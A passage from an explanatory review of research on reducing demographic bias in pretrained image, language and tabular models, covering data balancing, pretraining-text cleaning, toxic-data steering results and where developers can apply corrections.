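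For images, small changes to the fine-tuning data did work. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) pretrained a model to tell men from women, then fine-tuned it on 1,024 photographs of celebrities to recognise 11 attributes, one at a time. For four of the attributes, this produced more bias than starting from models pretrained on other features, such as hats.

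They then varied the photographs used to fine-tune a widely used pretrained model. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes, and the model's false positive rates for men and women differed by 46 percentage points. Raising the women's share to 30% reduced the gap to 27 points without lowering the AUC of 0.88. At 40%, the gap fell to 5 points and the AUC fell to 0.85. Reweighting the existing photographs instead of collecting new ones also narrowed the gap, but only to 17 points at the 40% setting.

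A second experiment tested how well models recognise household objects that look different in different countries. A model pretrained on geographically diverse pictures recognised 13.1% of the objects in a diverse test set, against 8.4% for one pretrained on ImageNet, a standard collection mostly from richer regions. Both were fine-tuned on 128 pictures, a tenth of them diverse. Doubling the diverse share, which took only about 13 more diverse pictures, raised the ImageNet model's score to 21.7%, so for this task a few relevant examples helped more than a better pretraining set.

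Wang and Russakovsky used one fairly small type of network and retrained all of it. They note that another study found more persistent bias, probably because it froze some of the network's layers. A company that trains only a small addition to a large model may therefore overwrite less of what the model already learned.

### Balancing pictures and captions

In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained over 150 versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, on a billion examples each. To balance the pretraining data, they dropped about 10% of the examples so that men and women appeared equally often and gender no longer correlated with occupation.

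The best time to clean the data depended on the kind of bias. The model's general preference for the word "man" over "woman", for pictures that gave no reason to choose either, depended mostly on the data it saw last, so switching to balanced data for the final 10% of training largely counteracted it. The association between gender and particular occupations fell gradually as the model spent more of its training on balanced data, whether early or late. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore recommend balancing the data from the start.

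They also tried removing correlations between gender and related objects, such as computers and briefcases. This helped with the general preference but made the occupational associations worse, probably because the balancing procedure could not satisfy so many constraints at once.

In a further test, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained a newer model, SigLIP, on ten billion higher-quality examples. Given one picture of a man and one of a woman, the model had to choose which showed, for example, a nurse. On a set of face photographs, balancing the training data reduced the largest gap for any occupation from 38.8 to 29.9 points, which means the model went from choosing one gender about 69% of the time to about 65%. Most of the bias remained. Accuracy on ImageNet rose slightly, from 77.0% to 77.5%. The researchers conclude that developers should combine balancing with in-processing and post-processing.

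### Prompting without fine-tuning

Many people now use language models without fine-tuning them, so they have no fine-tuning data that might overwrite the model's biases. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) studied four such models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Each test sentence mentioned two occupations and a pronoun, and the model had to decide which person the pronoun meant. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often the model chose that occupation when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she".

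Sivakumar and colleagues compared these biases in the models' basic word predictions with those in their answers to prompts. The correlation was at least 0.94 in every model, which they read as evidence that bias transfers. But the correlation can be high even when prompting greatly reduces bias. In Llama 3 70B, the largest model, a plain prompt reduced the average bias from 22 to 10 points, yet the correlation was still 0.94 because the same occupations leaned the same way, only less strongly.

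Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, had a smaller effect. It reduced average bias from 41 to 34 points in the model Mistral and from 31 to 29 in Falcon, and the pattern of bias across occupations stayed almost identical.

Special prompts gave uneven results. One method first asks the question with neutral placeholders in place of the loaded terms, then asks it again with the original words. It reduced bias in the smaller Llama model from 28 to 6 points but lowered accuracy by about five points, and the pattern of bias remained strong in Mistral and Falcon. Telling the models the reverse of each stereotype made three of the four biased in the opposite direction on many occupations, while Falcon largely kept its original pattern.

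Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that developers should build fairer pretrained models. That is reasonable for users who can only prompt, but the study did not test it. The researchers did not train a model on cleaner data, and they make no causal claim.

### Cleaning text before pretraining

Trhlik and colleagues ran the missing experiment on a small scale. They trained a language model from scratch on about 100 million words, which took just over 30 GPU-hours, and repeated the training with different versions of the text. To check that such a small model was informative, they first applied existing bias corrections to it and to BERT, and found that the corrections had very similar effects on both.

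In one version of the text, they used counterfactual augmentation, adding a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word, so that "he repaired the engine" also appeared as "she repaired the engine". The text grew by 59%. The model learned some aspects of language more slowly but nearly caught up, and its preference for stereotyped sentences stopped growing during training. Duplicating the same number of random sentences had much less effect on bias, so most of the effect came from swapping the genders.

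Toxic or hateful sentences made up 3.4% of the text. Deleting them reduced bias substantially, but deleting an equal number of harmless sentences did not. Having a large language model rewrite the toxic sentences helped surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewriting model introduced its own biases. Randomly changing references to race and gender throughout the text reduced bias more than gender swapping did and slightly improved the model's language skills.

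This is good evidence that cleaner text produces a less stereotyped pretrained model, but it doesn't show whether models built on that one treat groups more equally. Trhlik and colleagues measured bias by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to two sentences, and Steed and colleagues had found that such measures are weak predictors of disparities after fine-tuning. The small model was not capable enough for more realistic tests.

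Cleaning can also remove the wrong text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters that developers use against harmful content. The filters reduced harmful content but also made groups vulnerable to discrimination even less represented in the data.

Steed and colleagues' toxicity task suggests how this happens, since the classifiers tended to flag harmless comments that named a minority. Suppose a developer uses a similar classifier to filter a million harmless documents, of which 20,000 concern a minority. If it deletes 15% of those and 3% of the rest, 17,000 of the 967,600 remaining documents concern the minority, so their share falls from 2% to 1.76%. The developer may not notice this if the filter looks accurate overall, so they should check how much text about each group it deletes. Later users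 cannot recover the deleted documents from the model.

### When toxic data make correction easier

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, question whether developers should remove toxic text at all. They pretrained a language model with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, then added varying amounts from 4chan, an online forum with a lot of abusive content. After pretraining, they tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The table shows the average toxicity of their output on a scale from 0 to 100:

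| Later correction | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering changes the model's internal activity while it writes, pushing it away from a direction associated with toxicity. Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model trained on few toxic examples mixes up its representation of toxicity with unrelated concepts. With more examples, the representation becomes more distinct, so steering can target it with less damage to everything else. But steered models became more toxic again once 4chan made up more than 10% of the data.

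Li and colleagues' result is compatible with that of Trhlik and colleagues, who found that deleting toxic text reduced bias. Both teams found that toxic text makes an uncorrected model worse, but only Li and colleagues added a correction afterwards. The best pretraining data therefore depend on whether later users will apply the correction. Users who apply it benefit from the mixed data, but without it the model is more toxic than one trained on clean text.

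The result is only limited evidence about fairness between groups. Many of the test prompts were about demographic groups, but the study reports average toxicity, not the differences between groups. If toxicity fell from 50 to 30 in text about group A and from 40 to 10 in text about group B, the average would fall from 45 to 20 while the gap grew from 10 to 20 points.

Toxicity is also something a developer may want to suppress everywhere, whereas a model needs to know about gender to understand ordinary sentences. The problem with gender is the link a model makes between it and, say, surgery. Clearer representations could plausibly make such links easier to remove, as separate storage does in Creager's encoder. But Li and colleagues did not test this, and their findings do not justify adding sexist hiring records to a bank's or employer's data.

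### Fairness in a pretrained model for tables

For a bank, the closest equivalent of these models is a tabular foundation model, which predicts outcomes in a new table from labelled examples without further training. In August 2026, Kenfack and colleagues, whose results on 120 census tasks were discussed earlier, built fairness into the pretraining of one. They trained the model on 300,000 artificial datasets instead of cleaning records, and in each dataset they picked a feature at random to act as the protected attribute.

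As in LAFTR, an adversary was trained to predict the protected attribute. The method reversed the adversary's learning signal before passing it back, so the rest of the network learned to hide the attribute. This is in-processing applied during pretraining. A bank can then mark sex as protected in its examples, and the model hides it when assessing new applicants, whose records do not have to include their sex.

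Kenfack and colleagues also tested whether the model's internal representations, or embeddings, could serve as repaired data. They used census records from Alabama to predict whether people earned over $50,000, with sex, race and age as protected attributes. They trained logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees on the embeddings, the raw features, Zemel and colleagues' prototypes, and the output of the correlation remover.

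With boosted trees and sex as the protected attribute, the embeddings gave better combinations of accuracy and fairness than the prototypes and were competitive with the raw features. The correlation remover made the boosted trees much less fair. It worked best with logistic regression, a linear model that can't use the nonlinear traces of the protected attribute left in the data. Overall, the embeddings were the more dependable choice.

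Kenfack and colleagues then used boosted trees to try to recover the protected attributes. The average AUC was 0.783 from the raw features and 0.746 from the embeddings of a similar model without the fairness training. With the strongest fairness setting, it was 0.542, close to guessing. The mildest setting kept most of the information about the income label, lowering its AUC from 0.834 to 0.805.

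These comparisons cover one state and one label, and the method didn't always perform best. With age as the protected attribute, ordinary models trained with the reductions method had better trade-offs on equalized odds and equal opportunity. A larger obstacle for a credit bureau is that the model needs labels and group membership for each task, so the bureau can't compute one set of embeddings in advance and sell it to everyone. The pretrained model can serve many tasks because it produces a new representation for each. This avoids the need for a single fixed representation that is fair and accurate for all tasks, which is impossible.

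### Where to correct a pretrained model

A team with a known task, good examples and permission to fine-tune should usually begin by repairing its own data. It can see which disparities matter, and changing a few thousand examples takes much less work than repeating pretraining. Methods for changing the data are improving. Swapping "he" and "she" can produce sentences that don't fit their context, and training on them can weaken a model's language ability. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) uses a large language model to write more suitable context, then discards examples that the smaller model scores as doubtful. Fine-tuning on the remaining examples reduced gender bias without harming general language ability.

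Even so, the team can't assume that balanced data will produce a fair model. Balancing the data worked on Wang and Russakovsky's photographs but failed on Steed and colleagues' biographies. The team must therefore measure the finished model's errors for each group, and may still need to constrain training or adjust thresholds.

Cleaning before pretraining has the most support when people will use a model as is, through prompts or by matching pictures with words. Balancing SigLIP's data reduced occupational bias in this kind of use, which is direct evidence. The evidence is weaker for large language models, because none of these studies trained one on cleaned text and another on uncleaned text, then compared how the two treated different groups in the same later tasks. A developer about to train a new model can still justify balancing the data, since it costs little compared with training,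 but retraining an existing model for this reason alone would be risky.

The developer also has to keep correcting for bias after pretraining. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) shows that standard reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for following instructions well, perpetuates the model's biases. The paper proposes using about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ in demographic details, and adjusting the rewards so that the average reward is the same for both prompts in a pair. This made the model's answers more consistent while preserving their quality.

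Each pair has a label for whether the demographic details should affect the answer. A person's sex may matter in a question about medication but not in one about a job application. Someone who swaps or deletes words throughout a pretraining dataset can't make that distinction, because it depends on what the model is asked later.
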